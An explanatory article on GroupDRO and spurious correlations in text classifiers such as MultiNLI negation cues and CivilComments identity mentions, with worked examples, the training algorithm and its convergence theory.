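# Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) against spurious correlations in text classifiers

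## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on a spurious correlation?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) trains a machine-learning model by minimising the highest average loss among a fixed set of groups of examples, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Researchers use it mainly against spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without determining it. For example, a model that screens online comments may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse because abusive comments in its training data contain the word unusually often.

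A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Training it requires labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method, searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

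minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its label, f_θ the classifier and ℓ the loss. Every example carries the same weight in the sum.

People now usually build a text classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained model such as BERT, a neural network that has already learned general regularities of English from books and Wikipedia. They add a new output layer and continue training on the labelled examples for a few passes. BERT is old and small by current standards, but *Let Samples Speak* (2025) still used it for its text experiments, on the same two datasets that appear below.

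A core feature is a property of the text that is relevant to the correct label wherever the task arises, such as what a comment says about a person. A spurious attribute predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. *UNMASK* (2026) formally defines an attribute value a and a label y as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y) in the training distribution. This definition is broad enough to include the word "excellent" in a film review, but the paper also distinguishes the correlations present in a dataset from those a trained model exploits, which may be only some of them. A model's reliance on an attribute shows when changing the attribute shifts the prediction even though the correct label stays the same.

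Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a strict position, due to Gardner and colleagues, that every simple correlation between an input feature and a label is spurious in a language understanding task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature. Replacing one director's name with another in a film review does not change the sentiment, whereas removing "never" from a sentence may reverse its meaning. A reader therefore needs "never" to find the right label, even though the word alone does not determine it. A good classifier should ignore the director's name but must interpret negation in combination with the rest of the text.

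Models seem to rely on spurious features even when a better feature is available partly because the spurious ones are easy to learn. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, built a small artificial problem in which a core feature separated two classes almost perfectly and a spurious feature had a correlation of only 0.8 with the label. They gave the spurious feature four times the scale, which makes it faster to learn, and the ERM model relied mainly on it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result, that linear classifiers fitted on a network's internal representations favour the directions along which the data vary most. The paper relies on earlier work for the empirical claim that spurious cues in real text usually lie along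 those directions.

### Negation in natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). The standard dataset for work on spurious correlations is MultiNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

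Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted MultiNLI to test robustness. Their spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value, so three labels and two attribute values make six groups. The table gives training counts from Idrissi and colleagues, alongside invented hypotheses for the premise "The museum is closed on Mondays and opens at nine on every other day."

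| Label | Negation word? | Invented hypothesis | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | no | The museum is open seven days a week. | 57,498 |
| Contradiction | yes | The museum never closes. | 11,158 |
| Entailment | no | The museum opens at nine on Tuesdays. | 67,376 |
| Entailment | yes | The museum is never open on Mondays. | 1,521 |
| Neutral | no | The museum owns a large collection of clocks. | 66,630 |
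| Neutral | yes | There is no charge for admission. | 1,992 |

Of the 14,671 hypotheses with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. A model that favours "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "never" will usually be right. It will tend to be wrong on the two minority groups, entailment with negation and neutral with negation.

The pattern is strong, but only about 7% of the examples contain one of the four words, and 84% of contradictions contain none of them. On these counts, a classifier that answers "contradiction" when it finds a negation word and "entailment" otherwise would score 38.1%, less than five points above the 33.4% that comes from answering "entailment" every time. Negation is therefore a cue that a model can add to whatever else it has learned, rather than a substitute for reading the premise.

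The four-word list is also crude. Williams and colleagues give an example of a contradiction whose hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". It falls in the group without negation because "didn't" is not on the list. Idrissi and colleagues kept the list unchanged so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

### How annotation leaves clues behind

The link between negation and contradiction in MultiNLI comes largely from how the dataset was made. Williams and colleagues showed each crowdworker a premise and asked for three new sentences: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This procedure guarantees roughly equal numbers of each label, but it also rewards workers who find shortcuts, such as negating the premise to produce a definitely incorrect sentence.

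Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named such traces annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They ranked words by how much more often each occurs with a given label than expected by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction, and the list of four comes from this finding. Entailed hypotheses tended to use generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tended to add a purpose or a cause, and in SNLI, an earlier dataset built on image captions, they were also longer.

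Some of these habits may come from the instructions given to workers. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), which introduced SNLI, reproduces these instructions. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true description and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as an example of one that might be true. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed the workers, because the same generic nouns and purpose clauses recur across the data.

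Training a classifier on the hypothesis alone, with the premise removed, measures how well such clues predict the label. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so without clues in the hypothesis's wording the classifier should do no better than chance, about 33% for three balanced labels. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, ran this hypothesis-only test on SNLI with ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, and got 61.6% accuracy. The same network reached 89.4% with both sentences. One such clue is the phrase "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in contradictions in the SNLI training data and never with another label.

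Gururangan and colleagues had found much the same with a far simpler model that only registers which words and word pairs occur. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. The problem extends beyond those two datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), hypothesis-only models clearly beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, looks cleaner. Large language models that received only its hypotheses scored between 21% and 29%, below the random baseline. But that is a weaker test, because a model that is only prompted, rather than trained on the hypotheses, has no chance to learn the habits of the dataset's writers.

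Comparing the MultiNLI figures with the negation rule's 38% shows that the four words account for only a small part of the information about the label in the hypotheses. A model could perform equally well on all six groups and still rely on generic nouns or some other habit of the crowdworkers.

The hypothesis-only test shows that clues exist, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out whether models do by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only model classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it did not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers interpreted this gap as heavy reliance on artefacts. The gap is suggestive, but examples without telltale wording may also be harder for other reasons, and the split cannot distinguish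 between the two explanations. The researchers add that artefacts don't make any individual example wrong, but that the data over-represents certain kinds of contradiction, entailment and neutral statement.

### Identity mentions in toxicity detection

The second standard task uses texts that people wrote for their own purposes. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). These comments are the source of the dataset now known as CivilComments. Raters judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. For about 450,000 comments, raters also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities and other identities the text mentioned. The attribute is based on these mentions, not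 on the identity of the person who wrote the comment.

The version in common use comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face changing data. It has labels for eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. For training with GroupDRO, researchers often combine these into one yes-or-no attribute, whether the comment mentions any of the eight, which leaves four coarse groups. The examples in the table are again invented, and the counts come from Idrissi and colleagues.

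| Label | Identity mention? | Invented comment | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | yes | My Muslim neighbours organised the street party this year. | 90,337 |
| Non-toxic | no | The new bus timetable starts in March. | 148,186 |
| Toxic | yes | You are an idiot, and your Christian friends must be tired of you. | 17,784 |
| Toxic | no | Whoever wrote this is a moron. | 12,731 |

Among comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of those that don't. In the original data, the rate varies by identity, from 13.7% for comments that mention women to 28.4% for those that mention homosexuality. Borkan and colleagues say such imbalances may come from who takes part in the forums, raters' biases, and how the comments were selected for labelling. People also attack some identities online far more often than others.

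This correlation differs in kind from the one in MultiNLI, where a negation word makes "contradiction" the best single guess. An identity mention doubles the odds that a comment is toxic, but 84% of comments with a mention are still non-toxic. Non-toxic comments that mention an identity, for which the correlation is misleading, are a large group, making up a third of the training set. The classes are also imbalanced. Only 11.3% of comments are toxic, so a classifier that always answered "non-toxic" would be right 88.7% of the time and catch no toxic comments.

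Tests of an early version of Perspective API, a public toxicity scorer, gave direct evidence that a deployed classifier relied on identity words. Borkan and colleagues ran it on template sentences that were clearly toxic or clearly harmless regardless of which identity term filled the slot. They paired harmless sentences containing a given term with toxic sentences that lacked it. For "gay", the classifier scored the toxic sentence higher in only 57% of pairs, and for "homosexual" in 43%, which is worse than chance. For "male" and "female", it ordered nearly every pair correctly.

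### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so errors confined to a small group barely lower it. Entailment with negation makes up 0.7% of the MultiNLI training set. In a test set with the same proportions, a model could misclassify every such example and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. If it misclassified every example in both minority groups, it would lose 1.7 points.

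Worst-group accuracy is the remedy in general use: compute accuracy separately for each group and report the lowest figure. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with ERM, it reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues used a smaller version of BERT and measured 92.2% on average against 56.0% for the worst of sixteen groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. (These groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities.)

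The measure is useful only with enough rare examples. MultiNLI's public development set holds about 5% of the data, so a proportional share would include only about 150 entailments with a negation word. Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the training and development data and split them again, using half for training, a fifth for validation and the rest for testing.

A low worst-group score does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on a spurious correlation. The ERM model of Koh and colleagues had only 57.4% accuracy on toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, but associating identity with toxicity would have improved its accuracy on those comments. The more likely cause is that toxic comments are scarce overall. When Koh and colleagues simply sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%. The identity pattern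 is clearer in a model they trained to balance its losses on the two classes. It correctly classified 92.6% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians, but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. Even this gap may partly reflect the labels, since raters might disagree more often about comments on some identities than on others.

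## Why should minimising the worst group's loss discourage a shortcut?

The ERM objective is already a weighted average over groups. Split the training set into m groups, let n_g be the number of examples in group g, and let L_g(θ) be the classifier's average loss on them. ERM then amounts to

minimise over θ: Σ_g (n_g/n) L_g(θ)

so each group counts in proportion to its size, just as it does in average accuracy.

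These weights make sense if the classifier will meet the same mix of groups after training. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the more general framework behind GroupDRO, is for cases where it may not. It starts from an uncertainty set 𝒬, a collection of distributions that the test data might follow, and minimises the loss under the least favourable one:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

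Here E_Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. As Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, the test loss cannot exceed this worst-case loss if the true test distribution belongs to the set. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside the set, so the choice of set matters a great deal. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the method should help against shortcuts because, ideally, a spurious correlation in the training data will not hold in every distribution in the set.

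GroupDRO fills the set with mixtures of the groups. Let P_g be the distribution of examples in group g. The uncertainty set contains every distribution of the form

Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m, where each q_g ≥ 0 and the q_g add up to 1

This includes the training distribution, an even mixture of all the groups, and distributions that consist of one group only. There are infinitely many mixtures, but finding the worst one is easy. For a fixed classifier, the loss on a mixture is Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), a weighted average of m numbers. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, and it reaches that value when all the weight falls on the group with the highest loss. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (or a tie between several), and the objective reduces to

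minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

In practice, L_g is the loss on the training examples of group g, used as a proxy for the loss on new examples from that group.

Computing the maximum requires a group label for every training example, but the classifier itself receives only the text. Sagawa and colleagues assume that group labels are unavailable at test time, so the classifier cannot apply a separate rule to each group. It can still read the word "never" or "Muslim" in the text, but the group also depends on the correct label, which the classifier has to predict.

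### A shortcut rule and a content rule

Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments, and in 90% of them, a comment is toxic exactly when it contains an identity term. A shortcut rule labels every comment with an identity term toxic and every other comment non-toxic. A content rule classifies comments by their meaning and misclassifies 15% of each group.

| Group | Comments | Errors of the shortcut rule | Errors of the content rule |
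|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, identity term | 450 | 0% | 15% |
| Non-toxic, no identity term | 450 | 0% | 15% |
| Non-toxic, identity term | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| Toxic, no identity term | 50 | 100% | 15% |
| All comments | 1,000 | 10% | 15% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 15% |

With the error rate as the loss, ERM selects the shortcut rule and GroupDRO selects the content rule. Log loss leads to the same choices. If each rule's confidence matches its overall accuracy, 90% for the shortcut and 85% for content, the shortcut has an average log loss of 0.33 and a worst-group log loss of 2.30, while both are 0.42 for the content rule. GroupDRO would even select a coin toss over the shortcut, since a coin toss errs on only half of each group.

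ERM's choice is correct if the data stay as they are. The shortcut rule's error rate equals the share of comments that break the pattern, so it remains the better rule until that share passes 15%. In this example, GroupDRO gives up five points of average accuracy to protect against a change in the mix of comments.

A real network can combine both kinds of evidence rather than follow only one rule, but the argument still holds because some mixtures in the uncertainty set break the correlation. In an even mixture of the four groups, half the comments with an identity term are toxic, and so are half of those without one. The term alone then carries no information about the label, so a classifier gains nothing overall by relying on it.

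Giving every group equal weight would also have selected the content rule, with an average error of 15% against the shortcut's 50%. But equal weighting and GroupDRO can select different classifiers when some groups are harder than others. Suppose an uneven classifier has errors of 10%, 10%, 10% and 40% on the four groups, and an even classifier has 20% on each. The uneven one has the lower equal-weight average, 17.5% against 20%, but GroupDRO selects the even one because its worst-group error is 20% rather than 40%. Equal weights correct for differences in group size but not in difficulty. Matching GroupDRO's choice with fixed weights would require putting more than a third of the weight on the hard group, and therefore knowing in advance which group that was.

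### Why use groups at all?

GroupDRO requires someone to define the groups and label the examples. Protecting every possible subset of the data would avoid that work, but it means minimising the loss on the single worst training example, which Oren and colleagues call far too conservative. A milder version protects every subset above a chosen size, but it can fail in much the same way. In their toy example of six sentences, one of them ungrammatical, the language model equalises its performance by assigning a high probability to the ungrammatical sentence.

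Noise in labelled data is also a concern. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) warn in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that a subset may have a high observed loss by chance alone. In a toxicity dataset, the worst subset would probably fill up with mislabelled comments. Sagawa and colleagues note more generally that a broad uncertainty set can produce overly pessimistic models, tuned to test distributions that will never occur.

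Training a classifier to be robust to a very broad set of changes in the data can make it no more robust than ordinary training would. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied DRO as a game in which an adversary reweights individual training examples to maximise the loss. The reweighted data may differ from the original by at most δ, as measured by an f-divergence (one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions). They proved that when the loss is the error rate, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error also has the lowest ordinary error.

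Every misclassified example has a loss of 1 and every other example has a loss of 0, so the adversary does the most damage by shifting weight onto the misclassified examples. The damage depends on how many there are, not which ones they are. If the adversary can at most double the weight of any comment, the shortcut rule's error rises from 10% to 20% and the content rule's from 15% to 30%, so the shortcut rule still has the lower error. The ranking changes only when the adversary is strong enough to push both errors to 100%, where the two rules tie.

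The results are weaker for the smooth losses used in actual training, such as the log loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, assumptions they acknowledge are strong, the robust objective still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. For finite data and two classes, they show that any point where the robust objective has zero gradient is also a zero-gradient point for ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises outliers more. A steeper loss may well produce a somewhat different classifier from ERM's, but there is no reason for the difference to favour core features.

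Their remedy was to tie the weights together. A user sorts the examples into groups, and the adversary must give all the examples in a group the same weight. It now matters which examples are wrong, because errors that cluster in one group offer the adversary a target. For one common divergence and a moderate limit δ, the worst-case error becomes

overall error + √δ × (standard deviation of the group errors)

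where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation. In the worked example, that comes to 10% + 30% × √δ for the shortcut rule and a flat 15% for the content rule. The content rule wins once δ exceeds 1/36, a shift just large enough to raise the two minority groups from 10% to 15% of the data. GroupDRO in the form that Sagawa and colleagues use drops the limit and allows any mix at all.

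Hu and colleagues also tested the idea on text, using linear classifiers and the 20 Newsgroups collection of online discussion posts. They merged the original topics into seven classes and kept the topics as groups. ERM had an ordinary error of 19.0%, which rose to 35.6% under the worst permitted shift in topics. Reweighting individual examples made both errors worse, at 20.6% and 37.8%. Reweighting whole groups gave 23.3% and 31.1%, so compared with ERM it reduced the worst-case error by 4.5 points but raised the ordinary error by 4.3. The experiment tested changing topics rather than spurious correlations, but it supports the theoretical claim that group structure matters, because the robust method improved robustness only when it used groups.

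### Could fixed weights do the same job?

The uneven and even classifiers suggest that GroupDRO might just be reweighting with well-chosen weights. This is true for convex losses, where a straight line between any two points on the loss's graph never passes below the graph. Logistic regression has a convex loss, unlike neural networks.

Sagawa and colleagues prove the equivalence by treating the objective as a game in which one player chooses the parameters θ to lower the loss and the other chooses the group weights q to raise it. If the loss is convex and both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets, the order of play does not affect the outcome, and there is a pair (θ*, q*) at which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. The GroupDRO solution θ* therefore also minimises an average loss with the weights fixed at q*. The vector q* gives weight only to the groups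 with the highest loss, because otherwise the second player could raise the average by shifting weight to those groups.

The equivalence between GroupDRO and fixed reweighting can fail when the loss is not convex. In a two-point counterexample from Sagawa and colleagues, the GroupDRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. A simplified version has three candidate models. A compromise model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, and two specialists each have a loss of 0 on one point and 1.0 on the other. The compromise has a weighted average loss of 0.6 under any weights, while the specialist for the more heavily weighted point has 0.5 or less, so reweighting always selects a specialist. This could not happen with a convex loss, because a model halfway between the specialists would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points,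 lower than the compromise's 0.6.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, argue that running one of the usual efficient DRO algorithms, which adjust group weights during training, differs little in practice from training once on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. They prove that even without convexity, every local minimum of the DRO objective is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses, meaning a point where the average's gradient is zero. That point need not be a minimum of the average. If it is a local maximum, training on the average would move away from it. But they argue that the usual DRO algorithms cannot find such solutions either. They also cite evidence that the loss surfaces of large networks are nearly flat in most directions along the path of training, which makes such solutions unlikely.

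That conclusion is compatible with the practical objection of Sagawa and colleagues. They point out that the right weights depend on the GroupDRO solution, so finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. On this view, GroupDRO helps because it searches for the weights, whereas standard choices such as the inverse of group size are guesses. Experiments are needed to show whether those guesses are good enough on text.

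Słowik and Bottou were writing about a wider argument over whether to fix biased models by changing the algorithm or by curating the data, and they also prove a converse. Any local minimum of a weighted average is a local minimum of a modified DRO objective,

minimise over θ: max over g of (L_g(θ) − r_g)

in which the constants r_g equal the group losses at that solution. The constants state how much loss is acceptable in each group. In the worked example, the shortcut rule becomes the best choice if r_g is 0% for the two large groups and 100% for the two small ones. Picking a set of weights thus involves an implicit judgement about which gaps between groups to tolerate, and so does plain GroupDRO, which sets all the constants to zero.

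### What the argument assumes

GroupDRO needs known groups, so somebody must name the spurious attribute before training and record it for each example. A text search is enough to label negation words, but human raters had to label identity mentions in CivilComments.

The groups must also separate the comments that fit the shortcut pattern from those that break it. Suppose the 1,000 comments are split into just two groups, those with an identity term and those without. The shortcut rule misclassifies 50 of the 500 comments in each group, so its worst-group error is 10%, and GroupDRO selects it over the content rule. Grouping by label alone has the same result. Separating the two kinds of comment requires grouping by label and attribute together.

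*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives a numerical example of the same failure. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂, and the groups are two environments that differ only in the amount of noise. The best linear predictor gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other, so a mixture of the two still gives X₂ a large weight, even though its relation to Y will change in other environments. Minimising the worst environment's loss therefore cannot discard a correlation that all the environments share.

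*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) reports a similar result from an image experiment. The colour of a handwritten digit predicted the label better than its shape did in both training environments, but colour was more predictive in one than in the other. The solution with the lowest worst-environment training loss relied more on colour than some other solutions did. Penalising the difference between the two losses more strongly made the model rely more on shape, but raised the training losses.

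GroupDRO also assumes that the test data are a mixture of the training groups. The proportions may change in any way, but the comments within each group must resemble those in training. If people start attacking a religious group with a slur absent from the training data, no reweighting of the training groups can represent the new comments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes going beyond these mixtures by allowing negative weights on some groups, which extrapolates the differences seen in training.

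The losses of different groups must be comparable, too, because the maximum treats a loss of 0.5 as equally bad in every group. Słowik and Bottou consider a group whose data were collected so poorly that its loss stays high for any model. GroupDRO then optimises for that group alone, and may severely worsen the losses of other groups to reduce that group's loss slightly. Oren and colleagues had a similar problem with language models, where the log loss is naturally higher on topics with more varied text. Training concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. They corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on each topic.

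Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the problem with two sources of data. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be chosen for both under squared loss. The estimate 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29 on the two sources, and 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss is lower, although 0.25 of the loss on the random source is unavoidable. Agarwal and Zhang instead minimise the worst regret, which is the loss in excess of the best available choice for each source. The worst regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so their method selects 0.3.

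Regret is not always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case in which minimising regret selects a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 over one with losses of just above 0.5 and 0.4. DRO selects the second model, which they consider arguably the right choice.

Subtracting a baseline or using regret doesn't help with the usual groups on text. Every group in MultiNLI and CivilComments has a single label, so a classifier that always gives that label makes no errors in the group. The lowest achievable loss for each group on its own is therefore zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. The difficulty comes from conflict between groups. If many non-toxic comments that mention an identity read just like toxic ones, because raters disagreed about them, a classifier can improve on that group only by missing more toxic comments.

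Finally, each group needs enough examples. An error rate of 15% measured on 50 comments has a standard error of about five percentage points, compared with 1.7 points on 450 comments, so chance may determine whether a small group looks like the worst one. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that GroupDRO relies on each group's training examples being representative of the group, and that they often aren't for small minority groups. They enlarge the uncertainty set so that the distribution within each group may also shift, by an amount proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. A large network can also memorise a small group, driving the group's training loss to zero without learning anything that transfers to new examples.

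### What a low worst-group loss leaves open

Even when all these conditions hold, GroupDRO constrains only the losses, not the features that produce them. Suppose a third classifier for the 1,000 comments uses content but also treats identity terms as weak evidence of toxicity. It errs on 5% of comments in each of the two large groups and 14% in each of the two small ones. GroupDRO selects this classifier over the content rule, whose worst-group error is 15%. The classifier still uses the shortcut, but it is accurate enough otherwise that its worst-group error is lower.

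The objective also puts no direct pressure on shortcuts that the groups leave out. Sagawa and colleagues claim only that GroupDRO can prevent models from learning pre-specified spurious correlations. Suppose that, in every group, 90% of the toxic comments or 10% of the non-toxic ones contain a word in block capitals. A rule that labels a comment toxic whenever it contains such a word errs on 10% of each of the four groups. This rule beats the content rule under both ERM and GroupDRO, but its average and worst-group errors will both rise once abusive commenters stop using capitals.

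## How is a GroupDRO model trained?

Finding the worst group exactly would mean computing the loss on every training example before each update, and MultiNLI's training set has 206,175 examples. Neural networks are instead trained on small random samples, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on a few examples rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Sagawa and colleagues adapted SGD to GroupDRO by keeping group weights q₁, …, q_m, the mixture proportions from the uncertainty set, alongside the parameters θ.

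The algorithm needs a step size η_θ for the parameters and another, η_q, for the group weights.

```
start with q_g = 1/m for every group g
repeat T times:
  1. choose a group g, each with probability 1/m
  2. draw an example (x, y) from group g
  3. q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q × loss(θ; x, y))
  4. divide every weight by the sum of all the weights
  5. θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × gradient of loss(θ; x, y)
```

Line 1 samples every group with equal probability, whatever its size. If the algorithm drew examples from the whole training set, a group's influence on θ would depend on its size as well as its weight, and large groups would dominate again. Line 3 never lowers a weight, because the loss is never negative. Weights fall only through the rescaling in line 4, so a group loses weight when its loss is low relative to the other groups' losses, whatever its absolute value. Line 5 is an ordinary SGD step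 multiplied by the group's weight. Averaged over the random draws, it moves θ along the negative gradient of the weighted loss Σ_g q_g L_g(θ).

### A numerical trace

In practice, a batch usually contains examples from several groups, and the code updates all the group weights at once. Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.9, and η_q is 0.1. In the first step, the third weight becomes 0.25 × exp(0.15) = 0.290. The four new weights add up to 1.072, and dividing by that total makes the third weight 0.271. The table continues the calculation with the losses held fixed.

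| Group | Loss | Weight at start | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.238 | 0.132 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.484 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.265 | 0.047 |

The fourth group gains weight at first because its loss of 0.9 is above the initial weighted average of 0.675. It loses weight once the third group dominates and the average rises above 0.9.

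In real training, a group with 95% of the weight would probably improve. Suppose that after step 50, the third group's loss drops to 0.3 and the others stay the same. Its weight starts to fall immediately, but slowly. With equal starting weights, each weight is proportional to exp(η_q × the sum of that group's losses so far), so the high losses from the first fifty steps still raise the third group's weight. That weight is 20 times the fourth group's at step 50, and the ratio shrinks by about 6% per step, so the two weights take another fifty steps to become equal, at about 0.50 each. During that time, the model trains mostly on a group that is no longer the worst.

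### Why not always train on the worst group?

Switching all the weight to the currently worst group would avoid this delay. Sagawa and colleagues describe the earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues as working this way, and report that it was unstable in some settings. They consider the gradual update important for stability and for proving that their algorithm converges.

Training on only the worse group at each step can make the parameters oscillate. In a model with one parameter θ, let the two groups' losses be (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². The higher loss is smallest at θ = 0, where both losses are 1. If each step uses only the worse group and η_θ is 0.1, θ ends up alternating between about 0.11 and −0.11, because each step overshoots 0, where the worse group changes. If the group weights change gradually instead, with η_q also 0.1, they approach one half each. The two groups' gradients then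 cancel at θ = 0, and θ settles there.

Random variation in the batches adds to the problem, because a few unusually hard examples can make the wrong group look worst. A method that switches completely would then train only on that group for the whole step. With the gradual rule and η_q = 0.1, overestimating one group's loss by 1.0 raises its weight by at most about 10%.

### What the convergence bound covers

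Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex in the parameters. Their result applies to the average of the parameter values over all T steps. If ε_T is the amount by which the worst-group loss of this averaged model exceeds the lowest achievable value, then

E[ε_T] ≤ 2m √(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m)/T)

where

- E is the average over the algorithm's random draws,
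- m is the number of groups and T the number of steps,
- B_Θ is the maximum length of the parameter vector,
- B_∇ is the maximum length of the loss's gradient,
- B_ℓ is the maximum value of the loss.

The error bound is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many steps. With six groups and all three constants set to 1, the bound is about 63/√T, which reaches 0.1 after roughly 400,000 single-example steps. The factor m outside the root comes from the uniform choice of group. Each step uses one example from one group to estimate the weighted sum over all groups, so the proof multiplies that example's loss and gradient by m, which makes the estimates noisy.

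The bound would cover a logistic regression fitted on fixed text features if the features and parameters are bounded. It does not cover a fine-tuned transformer such as BERT, whose loss is not convex, so gradient steps may lead to a poor solution. Averaging the parameters may not help, since the average of two good networks can be a bad one. In practice, researchers train BERT with AdamW, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, and keep the parameters from a single point in training.

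Even in the convex case, the bound applies to the loss on new examples only if every draw in line 2 is a new example from the group. Fine-tuning reuses the same examples for several passes, so the bound then applies only to the worst-group training loss.

### Faster algorithms

Later work has reduced the number of examples that the convex theory requires. In *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) report that the original algorithm needs on the order of m² log m/ε² examples to bring the error down to ε, which they attribute to the high variance of its gradients. Drawing one example from every group at each step reduces this number to the order of m log m/ε².

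Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, proposed a method that draws only one example per step. It chooses group g with probability q_g instead of 1/m, then takes a full gradient step without multiplying by the weight. Because low-weight groups are rarely drawn, the method divides the loss by q_g when it updates the weights. The idea comes from algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only the chosen machine's payout. Soma and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least about m/ε² examples in general, and gave a version of their method that matches this limit.

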